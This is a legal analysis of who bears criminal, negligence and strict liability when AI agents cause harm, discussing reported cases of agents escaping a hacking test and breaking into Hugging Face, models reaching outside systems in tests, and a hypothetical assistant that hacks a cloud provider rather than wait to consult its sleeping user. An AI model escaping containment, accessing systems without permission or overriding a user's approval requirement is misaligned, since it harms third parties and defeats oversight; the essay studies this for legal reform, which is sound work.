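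Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The replacement shows how serious the conduct was, but it also introduces a human intention for which prosecutors lack evidence.

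A developer could still meet the condition if, for example, its staff saw that an agent had entered a hotel's private systems and left it running because the task was nearly finished. From then on, the access would be hard to call inadvertent. Merely accepting a risk that an agent might break in seems insufficient, even if inexcusable, so provision (B) leaves out the kind of recklessness that matters most for AI agents.

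President Trump's June 2026 executive order has not changed this. Section 4 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This covers only conduct that is already illegal, and the order requires officials to act consistently with existing law. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order may make prosecutors more willing to bring a difficult case, but only Congress can remove the requirement that makes it difficult. According to Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

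### The British statute has a similar gap

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they make a computer do something to get access to a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so the section would cover someone like Morris. Mishcon de Reya doubt it covers a developer whose agent breaks out of a test, and suggest the law may lack an offence of recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system.

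Section 3 comes closer to such an offence. It applies to someone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether this will impair the computer's operation, hinder access to data or make the data less reliable. "Doing" an act includes causing it to be done, so the wording fits a company that deploys an agent better than the American word "accesses" does. But although recklessness about the impairment is enough, the person must also know at the time that the act is unauthorised. A developer that starts a test expecting its agents to stay within it does not know that they will do something unauthorised elsewhere, so section 3 does not cover that developer.

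The section could apply to a website overloaded by booking agents, even though the site is open to the public. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had lost his job used a program to send his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email did not extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A developer that only wants to book rooms is in a different position at first, because it does not mean to disrupt the site. But if a hotel told the developer to keep its agents away because they were crashing the site, and the developer sent them back anyway, it would know that the visits were unauthorised and that another crash was likely.

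### Were the July tests reckless?

If recklessly letting an agent break into someone else's computers were an offence, the case against OpenAI would begin with its choice of test. The company instructed capable models to exploit software flaws, turned off some safeguards, and left a connection to the outside through a program that fetched software packages. Cohen and colleagues argue that this combination could amount to disregarding a known risk.

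Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* takes the opposing view and compares OpenAI's test to a car crash test. Car makers deliberately remove protections to find out what happens without them, and AI developers routinely lower safeguards to measure what a model can do. The article concludes that the test lacks the usual signs of criminal recklessness because OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face and tried to contain them.

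The comparison to a crash test is a good defence of lowering the safeguards. Testers learn little about how well a model could attack if it refuses to attack anything, and other people benefit from knowing. The comparison is a weaker defence of running the test without the monitoring that OpenAI already had, because observing a crash test does not spoil it. OpenAI would need a good reason for leaving the monitoring off, such as a high cost or a serious effect on the results.

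OpenAI's knowledge before 11 July also weakens the comparison. If a car had already broken through the barrier at a test track, its maker would need to do more before the next run than point to the barrier. OpenAI had found a serious compromise of its own systems on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Whoever approved the resumption presumably knew about the compromise, though not necessarily about the agents' message board. But OpenAI had made repairs, and someone who sincerely but wrongly believes they have fixed a problem has not consciously disregarded it.

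The decision to restart without monitoring therefore seems a better basis for a charge of recklessness than the decision to lower the safeguards. Whether restarting was a gross deviation depends on what the people involved were told about the compromise and why they thought the repairs were enough. A German court would similarly ask whether they seriously trusted those repairs or had resigned themselves to another escape.

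Anthropic's incidents show why awareness of a risk matters to recklessness. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, a configuration error had left some test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. Masnick explains that some prompts also described the environment as a simulation, so the models took the internet connection to be part of it. If Anthropic's staff believed that the environments were sealed, they may have been careless, but they did not knowingly risk a real intrusion. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the activity, so their losses might never have come to light if Anthropic had not reviewed its records.

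As far as public reports show, neither company's incidents had led to criminal charges by mid-October 2026. Mills describes proof of human intent as the main difficulty in prosecuting OpenAI. Officials have instead used powers that do not require proof of an intentional break-in. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general has also opened an inquiry. Members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to the company's chief executive for answers (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

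The non-profit LASST's lawsuit relies on California's anti-hacking law, which may be more favourable to it than the CFAA. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit said the California law concerns "the person accessing or causing the access" (quoted by McCarthy). LASST could argue that OpenAI caused the access even if no employee chose it. LASST brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks for a ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI, including through its agents. Constantin cites CNBC as saying that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue AI systems.

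### How a company becomes aware of a risk

The complaint also lists incidents that came to light after July, including a May attack on RubyGems, a software repository for the Ruby programming language. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. These cases are good evidence of what its agents could do before the Hugging Face intrusion. They are evidence of recklessness in July only if someone at OpenAI knew about them by then. If staff first learned of the RubyGems attack in August while reading old logs, they could not have considered it when making a decision in July.

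Later tests are different, because everyone at OpenAI who approves one can now be expected to know about the published cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know this might happen. He also says that another incident would be "at a minimum knowing", but that goes too far under the definitions used here. Earlier incidents prove that a company knew another was possible, which is enough awareness for recklessness, but knowledge requires practical certainty.

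This also weakens a common argument that no one can be responsible when an agent commits a crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and discovers weeks later that it has set up a pyramid scheme. In Krook's analysis, neither the user nor the developer is liable, because the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. That may be true of the first such scheme, but a developer that has read reports of similar ones can foresee another, even if it can't predict the details. To close this gap in liability, Krook proposes several kinds of offence, including recklessness for users and strict liability for developers whose systems cause public harm. Recklessness could also close part of the gap for developers if legislators applied it to the decision to release or test an agent.

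A system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results and known risks, can provide similar evidence. If the booking fleet's system card reported that agents sometimes ignore a website's limits on visits, the developer could not deny knowing about that risk. A general warning that agents "may behave unexpectedly" would prove much less, since it gives no one a reason to take any particular precaution. Plaintiffs already use companies' tests in this way. *Bui-Ford v. Tesla, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2024) was a CFAA case about software updates that allegedly reduced the range of electric cars. The owners cited Tesla's testing before and after release as evidence that the company knew about the effect.

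It can be harder to show that a company was aware of a risk when different employees knew different parts of it. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so if one manager knew the risk and took it anyway, prosecutors don't need to combine what different employees knew. English courts have traditionally looked for the guilty state of mind among the people who direct the company, which makes large companies harder to convict.

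Some American courts have gone further. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. In 2010, however, another federal appeals court rejected this approach in a fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International*, because it could make a company guilty even if all the employees involved were innocent.

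Recklessness is especially hard to establish by combining what different employees know. If one engineer knows that agents can reach the internet and another knows that they are exchanging messages, nobody has considered the combined danger and decided to ignore it. The failure to pass on warnings is usually better described as negligence. It becomes reckless if a manager knows that warnings are not reaching the people who approve tests and does nothing about it.

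The doctrine of wilful blindness covers some companies that avoid learning the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Prosecutors need this doctrine less when they only have to prove recklessness, because someone who believes a harm is highly likely is already aware of the risk.

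### The advantage of not looking

Like a knowledge rule, a recklessness rule gives some advantage to a developer that never tests its agents or reads complaints. A developer can be reckless about the thirty hotels only if it has learned about them, so the rule does not apply to a competitor that keeps no records.

The advantage is smaller than under a knowledge rule, for two reasons. First, a developer that knows about a risk can defend itself by explaining why the risk was worth taking. Second, the competitor cannot avoid learning about risks that other companies have made public. Anthropic reviewed its own test records because of OpenAI's disclosure. A company that read the same disclosure and decided not to check would at least know that it was running tests of a kind that had gone wrong elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya expect that the next organisation in OpenAI's position will find it harder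 to plead ignorance.

Publishing incidents therefore makes it easier to hold other companies responsible, but it also creates evidence against the publisher. Ohm's comparison with a confession relied on detailed reports that came partly from OpenAI. If prosecutors treat every such report as an admission, companies will have a reason to write shorter ones. A duty to report serious incidents would take away that option, and courts could give weight to what a company did after discovering a problem. Neither step would reach a developer that was simply incurious, so the law needs a standard for such developers based on what they should have known.

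### What a recklessness rule would ask of developers

To show that it had considered a risk properly, a developer would need to test its agents in conditions close to those in which they will run. In OpenAI's later evaluation, different instructions and software changed the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold, so a test of one configuration may reveal little about another. The tests should measure harm to outsiders as well as success at the task, because an agent that books the room every time may still be crashing the hotel's website.

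Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision about safeguards before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment they are relying on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence. It can also be the best evidence that the company knew of the risk, so its value depends on the reasons it contains. A record that compared the safeguard's cost only with the company's own likely losses would show indifference to everyone else. The company should count outsiders' losses in full and explain why it rejected each cheaper or safer way of doing the same work.

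For a test like OpenAI's, the record would include why measuring the models' abilities required lower safeguards, and whether it also required turning off the monitoring. It would also include the name of someone with the authority to stop the test and the conditions under which they would stop it, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

A developer's justification for a risk may no longer hold after an agent gets past a barrier or a hotel complains. The developer should then pause the affected work, tell the people who approved it, and have them decide again with the new information. If they restart the work, they should record what has changed and why they expect the change to be enough. Fixing the hole the agent used may not prevent another escape if the agent was looking for any way out.

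## Negligence: reasonable care for an agent that acts unpredictably

A developer that never studies its agents' failures can still be negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known and done. Negligence is the usual basis for claims over harm that nobody intended. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) calls it the "general default" in American law. It applies to any activity without new legislation and lets people do useful but risky things as long as they are careful.

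### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an agent in the booking fleet overloads a small hotel's website, and the hotel loses $2,000 in bookings. To recover the money, the hotel must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would. It must also show that the breach caused the loss and that the loss was not too remote, meaning it was of a reasonably foreseeable type.

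The claim may fail because the developer owed the hotel no duty of care. People generally have a duty not to injure others or damage their property through carelessness, but English courts are much less willing to impose a duty to protect a stranger's finances. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that a negligence claim for economic loss requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. The fleet's developer has probably assumed no responsibility to the hotels its agents visit. A hotel could argue that crashing its server damaged its property, but if a court treated the lost bookings as a purely financial loss, the claim would probably fail however careless the developer had been.

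### How much care is reasonable

Where a duty exists, the developer must take reasonable care, which can leave some harm unprevented. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. To decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. Under the Hand formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution if

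B < P × L

For a precaution that prevents only some accidents, the right-hand side should include only the harm it would prevent.

Suppose the fleet's developer has none of the precautions discussed under recklessness, and could buy two other safeguards. The first costs $150,000 a year and prevents 80 of the 100 annual incidents. The second costs a further $60,000 and prevents the remaining 20.

| Safeguards | Annual cost | Incidents left | Harm left | Cost plus harm |
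|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| First only | $150,000 | 20 | $40,000 | $190,000 |
| Both | $210,000 | 0 | $0 | $210,000 |

Reasonable care requires the first safeguard, because it prevents $160,000 of harm for $150,000. It does not require the second, which would cost $60,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm. A developer that buys only the first has taken reasonable care, so the remaining 20 victims have no claim in negligence and bear the $40,000 themselves. Only strict liability would make the developer pay them. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK legal statement, has acknowledged that people ask about this kind of "liability gap", according to the Law Gazette.

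The result depends on what the developer has already done. If it had blocked its agents from the thirty hotels with the old booking system, only $120,000 of harm would remain, and the $150,000 safeguard would not be worth buying.

A developer also needs rough estimates of P and L to use the formula, so reasonable care includes gathering the information to make them. Suppose studying complaints costs $20,000 a year. A reasonable developer would pay for the study if it expected to find problems like the one at the thirty hotels, where a $1,500 fix prevents $80,000 of damage. A competitor that keeps no records can therefore be negligent about those hotels even though it has never heard of them.

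### Foreseeable harm by an unforeseeable route

An agent's behaviour can be surprising even when the harm it causes is not, so a claim may depend on how much detail the developer had to foresee. The Singapore lawyers convened by IMDA distinguish three kinds of foreseeability:

- The *risk* of harm is the possibility that the agent will harm someone at all. This matters mainly to whether there is a duty of care.
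- The *type* of harm is a category such as physical injury or financial loss. Victims can recover only for types that were reasonably foreseeable.
- The *manner* of harm is the particular way it came about. This generally does not have to be foreseeable.

The rule about manner comes from *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so the House of Lords allowed his claim. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), by contrast, a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges found that the crew could have foreseen the oil fouling the wharf but not burning it, so the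 wharf's owners could not recover damages for the fire.

Suppose a hotel's website blocks an agent's repeated visits, and the agent opens 400 sessions under invented names and crashes the site. The developer may never have imagined this, but lost bookings are an ordinary loss, so the hotel's claim could still succeed even though the loss happened in an unusual way. If the agent instead sent a false fire warning to make other guests leave, and one of them broke a leg on the stairs, the developer would have a better defence. Physical injury is a new type of loss for a booking service, and a court might find it too remote.

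The distinction between the type of harm and the manner in which it occurs can be very fine. One view in IMDA's group was that a company deploying a trading agent might not foresee it stealing from other users' accounts, but would foresee financial losses from bad trades. On this view, the theft would be only an unexpected *manner* of causing a foreseeable type of harm. This seems hasty, because bad trades mainly lose money for the company or its clients, while theft takes money from strangers.

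American courts have often asked whether harm to the particular victim was foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks. It exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The majority held that the railroad owed her no duty because the guard could not have foreseen any danger to her. Someone robbed by a trading agent might likewise have to show that its deployer should have foreseen a danger to outsiders.

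### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Some members of IMDA's group argued that because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen this and accepted the risk. They also pointed out that people choose how much autonomy to give an agent, for example by letting it use a web browser.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that it would be unfair for American law to let developers use unpredictability as a defence, because they make their systems less predictable and harder to understand to improve performance. In many states, judges consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty of care exists. Abungu would have them accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Juries would still decide from the details of the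 case whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help a hotel that lost bookings.

Treating all unpredictable behaviour as foreseen is problematic because a company that knows only that something may go wrong does not know which failure to prevent. But some precautions work without that knowledge, just as a lock keeps out burglars whatever they plan to steal. A developer can limit which systems an agent can reach, cap its spending and monitor it. If a general precaution would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, the developer's knowledge that agents are unpredictable should be enough for negligence. If only a precaution designed for that particular failure would have worked, the developer has a much better excuse.

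### The UK legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to harm caused by AI failures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The Taskforce's statement describes existing English law and takes no position on reform.

The Taskforce expects duties to vary along the supply chain. In its example, reported in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a company that makes a tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to notice them, and that they would cause harm. A company that makes a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty for an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use, because the model has so many possible uses. That reasoning is weaker for a general tendency of the model, such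 as getting around restrictions, because a developer can discover the tendency in its own tests without foreseeing each use.

Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that a claim may fail on breach if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. Predictability matters when a court is deciding whether the developer was careless, because nobody can take a specific precaution against a failure they cannot predict. The view that manner is irrelevant applies only after the court has found carelessness. At that stage, it is no defence that a foreseeable type of loss came about in an unexpected way.

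The Taskforce also considers whether an AI agent's own decision breaks the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. A knife manufacturer is not usually liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision intervenes. The Taskforce compares AI to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

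This falls short of automatic liability because victims must still prove the other parts of a negligence claim. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce accepts that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if there is no fault and the case is outside the narrow scope of product liability. The Taskforce's wording also refers to the kind of act, while IMDA's group focused on the type of harm. An English court could therefore find the trading agent's theft unforeseeable even if financial loss was foreseeable.

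### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

Victims must normally show that they would probably have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken proper care. Suppose the fleet's developer negligently fails to buy the $150,000 safeguard. A hundred businesses suffer losses, and nobody can tell which 80 the safeguard would have protected. If a court accepts the statistics, each business can show an 80% chance that the safeguard would have prevented its loss. All 100 would recover in full, for a total of $200,000, although the developer's negligence caused only $160,000 of harm.

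If the missing safeguard would have prevented 40 of the 100 incidents, each business could show only a 40% chance that the safeguard would have prevented its loss. None would recover anything, even though carelessness had caused $80,000 of harm.

Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" approach from medical malpractice, which sets compensation at the loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it. Each business would receive $1,600 in the first case and $800 in the second, so the developer would pay for exactly the harm it caused. This suits agents that cause many similar incidents, but English judges may resist it. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient whose late cancer diagnosis had reduced his chance of survival.

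Missing records need not defeat a claim, which reduces the advantage of keeping none. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise on its ships, which made a worker's hearing loss harder to prove, so the court treated the evidence of that loss generously. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would consider the same approach where a developer should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not.

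Experts could also rerun the agent with and without the missing safeguard, a test that isn't possible with a human driver after a crash. The results would give a probability that the safeguard would have prevented the harm, which may be all a court needs. Victims with small losses could share the cost of the tests.

### Alice's agent and the cloud provider

IMDA's group tested these rules on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent built by Company Y and has told it to ask her before any high-impact action. Her personal details are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z. One night she asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details. The hack causes Z further downtime and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.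 The agent writes in its reasoning that it should consult Alice, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

The group generally agreed that harm to outsiders was foreseeable if anyone in the chain was careless, but doubted that Y's relationship with Z was close enough for a duty of care. A duty to Z might amount to a duty to everyone in the world. The opposing argument was that companies design these agents for large-scale use, and those with the most control over the agents should have potential victims in mind.

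Alice seems to have taken reasonable care. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and having to stay awake to watch the agent would defeat its purpose. The company that supplied the browser tool also has a good defence, since the tool correctly carried out the actions the agent selected.

Y is the more promising defendant. The group thought Y could have tested whether the agent followed instructions or took illegal actions, and added safeguards if the results were poor. Alice's instruction worked only if the model followed it, but Y might have been able to enforce the same restriction with ordinary software that the agent could not override. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to follow instructions and told Y about any weaknesses.

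Remoteness was also in doubt, because hacking is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes. The group published its paper in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so the incident does not show that a personal assistant would do the same. But it does make it harder to argue that a break-in is unforeseeable.

Most members thought existing law could handle many such cases. They disagreed about whether the problems of proof were ordinary or exceptionally severe, and some thought it might be impossible to find out what had gone wrong inside a model. The group also recognised that the break-in might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care, in which case Z would have no claim in negligence.

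### Sorting cases by who did the planning

Even if harm is foreseeable in general, a court still has to divide responsibility between the user and the companies that made the agent. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes doing this according to how much of the planning the user handed over. A court would use the agent's logs to classify the particular step that caused the harm:

| Relationship | Example | Who is mainly responsible |
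|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls each step | Usual rules on defective products and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, user sets the goal | The agent chooses how to arrange a speaking slot | Developer or deployer, unless the user approved or controlled the harmful method |
| Collaborative planning, agent gives advice | A lawyer relies on citations from a chatbot | Depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the lawyer checked |
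| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the user's goal with another | Developer, under strict product liability |

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats the sponsorship as collaborative planning because it was a means to the man's goal, even though he had not authorised it. The break-in at Z would count as collaborative planning too. Alice chose the goal and the agent chose the method, so more of the responsibility would shift to the companies that let the agent do this without asking.

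Yao compares users like Alice to people who hire an independent contractor and are generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued for choosing a harmful method. Yao therefore has to put the developer or deployer in the agent's place. The rule could also reward users for supervising less, since a user who controls the method takes on more responsibility. Yao partly addresses this by reducing protection for users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority.

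Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care, which would require agents to get confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, check that they were still pursuing the user's goal, and keep secure logs. A court could check for these features without understanding the model's inner workings. But Yao counts any action that affects third parties as high-risk, which, taken literally, includes every hotel booking. A human check on every booking would cost five times the damage it prevented, so reasonable care cannot require one. It could require confirmation for unusual actions, such as opening hundreds of sessions on one website.

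### What care would demand of model developers and deployers

Members of IMDA's group disagreed about how to divide the work of preventing harm. Some thought model developers should only have to test for and guard against general risks, because developers cannot anticipate every use. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over how a model behaves. The Hand formula favours giving each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose the fleet has 500 deployers, and each could build its own version of the $150,000 safeguard for $1,000. That would cost $500,000 in total, so the developer should build it once for everyone. Asking outsiders to protect themselves would be even more wasteful. If each of the 200,000 businesses spent just $10, the total would be $2 million, ten times the harm.

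A model developer should therefore test for tendencies that appear across many uses, such as ignoring instructions or getting around access limits. It should train the model to avoid them, tell the companies that build and deploy agents which problems remain, and fix problems discovered after release. The Taskforce thinks that issuing safety updates may make it more likely that a software developer has assumed a duty of care, which A&O Shearman point out could discourage developers from issuing them. However, failing to issue an update could be a breach if a court found that a duty existed anyway.

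A deployer knows more than the developer about the particular job, so it should choose a suitable agent, give it only the access it needs, require approval for serious or irreversible actions, and step in when errors appear. If a travel company tells its agents to check every hotel's prices once a minute, it can prevent the resulting website crashes with almost no effort by changing the instruction. The developer might share the blame if it could easily have built in a limit on visits.

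Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should increase with their ability to understand the risks, so a deployer's duties depend partly on what the developer has disclosed. A deployer who is warned that agents sometimes exceed a website's visit limits can set a lower limit or monitor traffic. Company Y stated in its terms only that its agent might take unexpected actions and that users remained responsible for them. Z never agreed to those terms, so they could not by themselves take away Z's right to sue Y.

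## Strict liability: paying for harm without fault

Strict liability would make the booking fleet's developer pay for the $40,000 a year that outsiders still lose when the developer has taken reasonable care. A hotel would have to prove only that one of the fleet's agents caused its loss. Criminal law sometimes requires no fault either, as in prosecutions for bird deaths under wildlife law, but a civil court that imposes strict liability only orders the defendant to pay damages.

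### Why the developer would run fewer tasks

Strict liability would not make the fleet's developer more careful than the Hand formula requires. A developer that pays for all the harm wants to minimize the combined cost of safeguards and compensation, so it would buy the first safeguard, which costs $150,000, but not the second.

The number of tasks does change, for a reason the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1980. The remaining $40,000 of harm, spread over ten million tasks, comes to 0.4 cents a task. Suppose a million of these tasks check whether a restaurant has a free table, and each earns the developer 0.3 cents after running costs.

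| Rule | Earnings from the checks | Harm to outsiders | Compensation due | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $3,000 | $4,000 | $0 | Run them |
| Strict liability | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Drop them |

The checks do $1,000 more harm than good, but a negligence rule gives the developer no reason to stop them. Under strict liability, the developer will drop them unless users value them enough to pay another 0.1 cents each.

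A court applying negligence could in principle decide that the checks were not worth running at all, but courts rarely consider that question. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that courts look at how a person drove an SUV and do not weigh the risks and benefits of every decision to take one out for a drive.

Strict liability also removes the advantage of not looking for harm. A developer that keeps no records still pays $80,000 a year for the thirty hotels with the old booking system, so it saves money by finding out about them.

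Shavell's basic argument assumes that only the developer can prevent the harm. If a hotel could stop the crashes by changing a free setting on its server, full compensation would leave it little reason to do so. Courts can encourage the hotel to take care by reducing the award to a careless claimant, but this doesn't correct how much of an activity the hotel engages in. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both sides the right incentive about how much of their activities to engage in.

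Deployers raise a similar problem. A travel company that tells its AI agents to check prices every minute has no reason to change the instruction if the developer pays for the crashes that result. This problem is easier to solve, because the two companies have a contract and the developer can pass the cost on to the travel company.

The argument also assumes that whoever runs the agents collects the benefits. Suppose each table check also brings the restaurant an average of 0.2 cents in profit, from tables that would have stayed empty. The check is then worth 0.5 cents in total and does 0.4 cents of harm, but under strict liability the developer drops it because its own share of the benefit is only 0.3 cents. Negligence gives the better result here. Tests of what AI models can do are a more serious case, since the results help people who never pay for them. Governments therefore have a good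 reason to subsidise the tests, though this is a weak reason to leave Hugging Face to pay for a break-in.

Finally, strict liability has little effect on a developer with little money. A developer with only $10,000 to lose faces a cost of at most 0.1 cents a task, so it would keep running the checks.

### Escapes and explosions

Courts developed most forms of strict liability long before software existed, and an AI agent only partly meets their conditions. One of the oldest comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. If someone brings a thing onto their land for a non-natural use, and it is likely to do damage if it escapes, they must pay for the damage its escape causes. IMDA's group noted that Singapore's courts have applied the rule to hot works, such as welding. Some members thought an escape was a useful analogy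 for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of calling agents dangerous things.

"Escape" fairly describes how OpenAI's agents got out of their test. But English courts treat the rule as a protection for land, and stolen credentials and lost bookings do not damage land.

American courts apply a broader doctrine of strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting and crop dusting. Under Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common use.

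Weil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developing and deploying agents was clearly not a common activity. That claim is harder to make about an agent that books restaurants, but it remains true of training the most capable models, which few companies can afford. The condition about risk is a bigger obstacle for the fleet, because the harm it causes is rare and mainly lost income. A hacking test on a model that could shut down a hospital's equipment is a better candidate for strict liability.

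Under the older *Restatement (Second)*, courts also consider whether the activity's danger outweighs its value to the community, and developers would be able to point to many benefits. Weil and colleagues expect most courts to refuse to extend the doctrine to AI agents unless some major event forces them to reconsider.

Even where strict liability applies, it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity so dangerous, as Huberman (2020) explains in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), mink on a ranch killed their young because nearby blasting frightened them. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability, because upsetting mink is not what makes blasting dangerous. If a court held a developer strictly liable for a hacking test because the agents might break into other systems, the developer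 would have to pay for a break-in, but probably not for a defamatory email that an agent sent during the test.

### Tigers, dogs and cattle

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger mauls a neighbour, its owner must pay however good the cage was. A dog's owner is usually liable only if they were careless or knew the dog was dangerous. Solicitors Journal suggests that a predictable, low-risk AI tool might resemble a domestic animal, while a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions might resemble a wild one.

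For most agents, the rule about dogs seems more useful than the rule about tigers. Few dogs hurt anyone, so the law doesn't hold an owner strictly liable until there is evidence that their dog bites. After that, the owner pays for its bites however careful they are. Similarly, a developer whose tests showed that its agent gets around access limits would pay for every loss this tendency caused, however hard the developer had tried to suppress it. A developer that ran no tests might not know of the tendency, but the *Restatement (Third)* partly deals with this by including owners who had *reason* to know that their animal was dangerous.

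The rule about livestock may be a better model still. Cattle are not especially dangerous, but a farmer whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land must pay for the crops they trample, even if nobody proves the farmer was careless. A similar rule for agents that enter computer systems without permission would cover both the Hugging Face intrusion and the break-in at cloud provider Z by Alice's assistant. Courts would not have to decide whether AI agents in general are dangerous. The rule would not help a hotel whose public booking page crashed because of an agent, since the agent was allowed to use the page.

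### The agent as an employee

An employer's vicarious liability is also strict, but it doesn't currently cover AI agents because they cannot commit a legal wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Legislators could remove that obstacle, but courts would then have to decide who the employer was. Courts usually ask who has the right to control how the work is done. That test is simple to apply when one company builds an agent and runs it for its own business, but much harder when one company trains the model, another turns it into an agent and a third sells it to the user. Weil and colleagues suggest that courts might start with the developer and shift responsibility to users as they become more sophisticated.

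Employers are also liable only for what employees do in the course of their work. The law distinguishes a minor detour, for which the employer is still liable, from a "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own. An AI agent that crashes a website while booking a room is still doing its job. Weil and colleagues think the principal would probably not be liable under this rule if the agent pursued different goals from the principal's.

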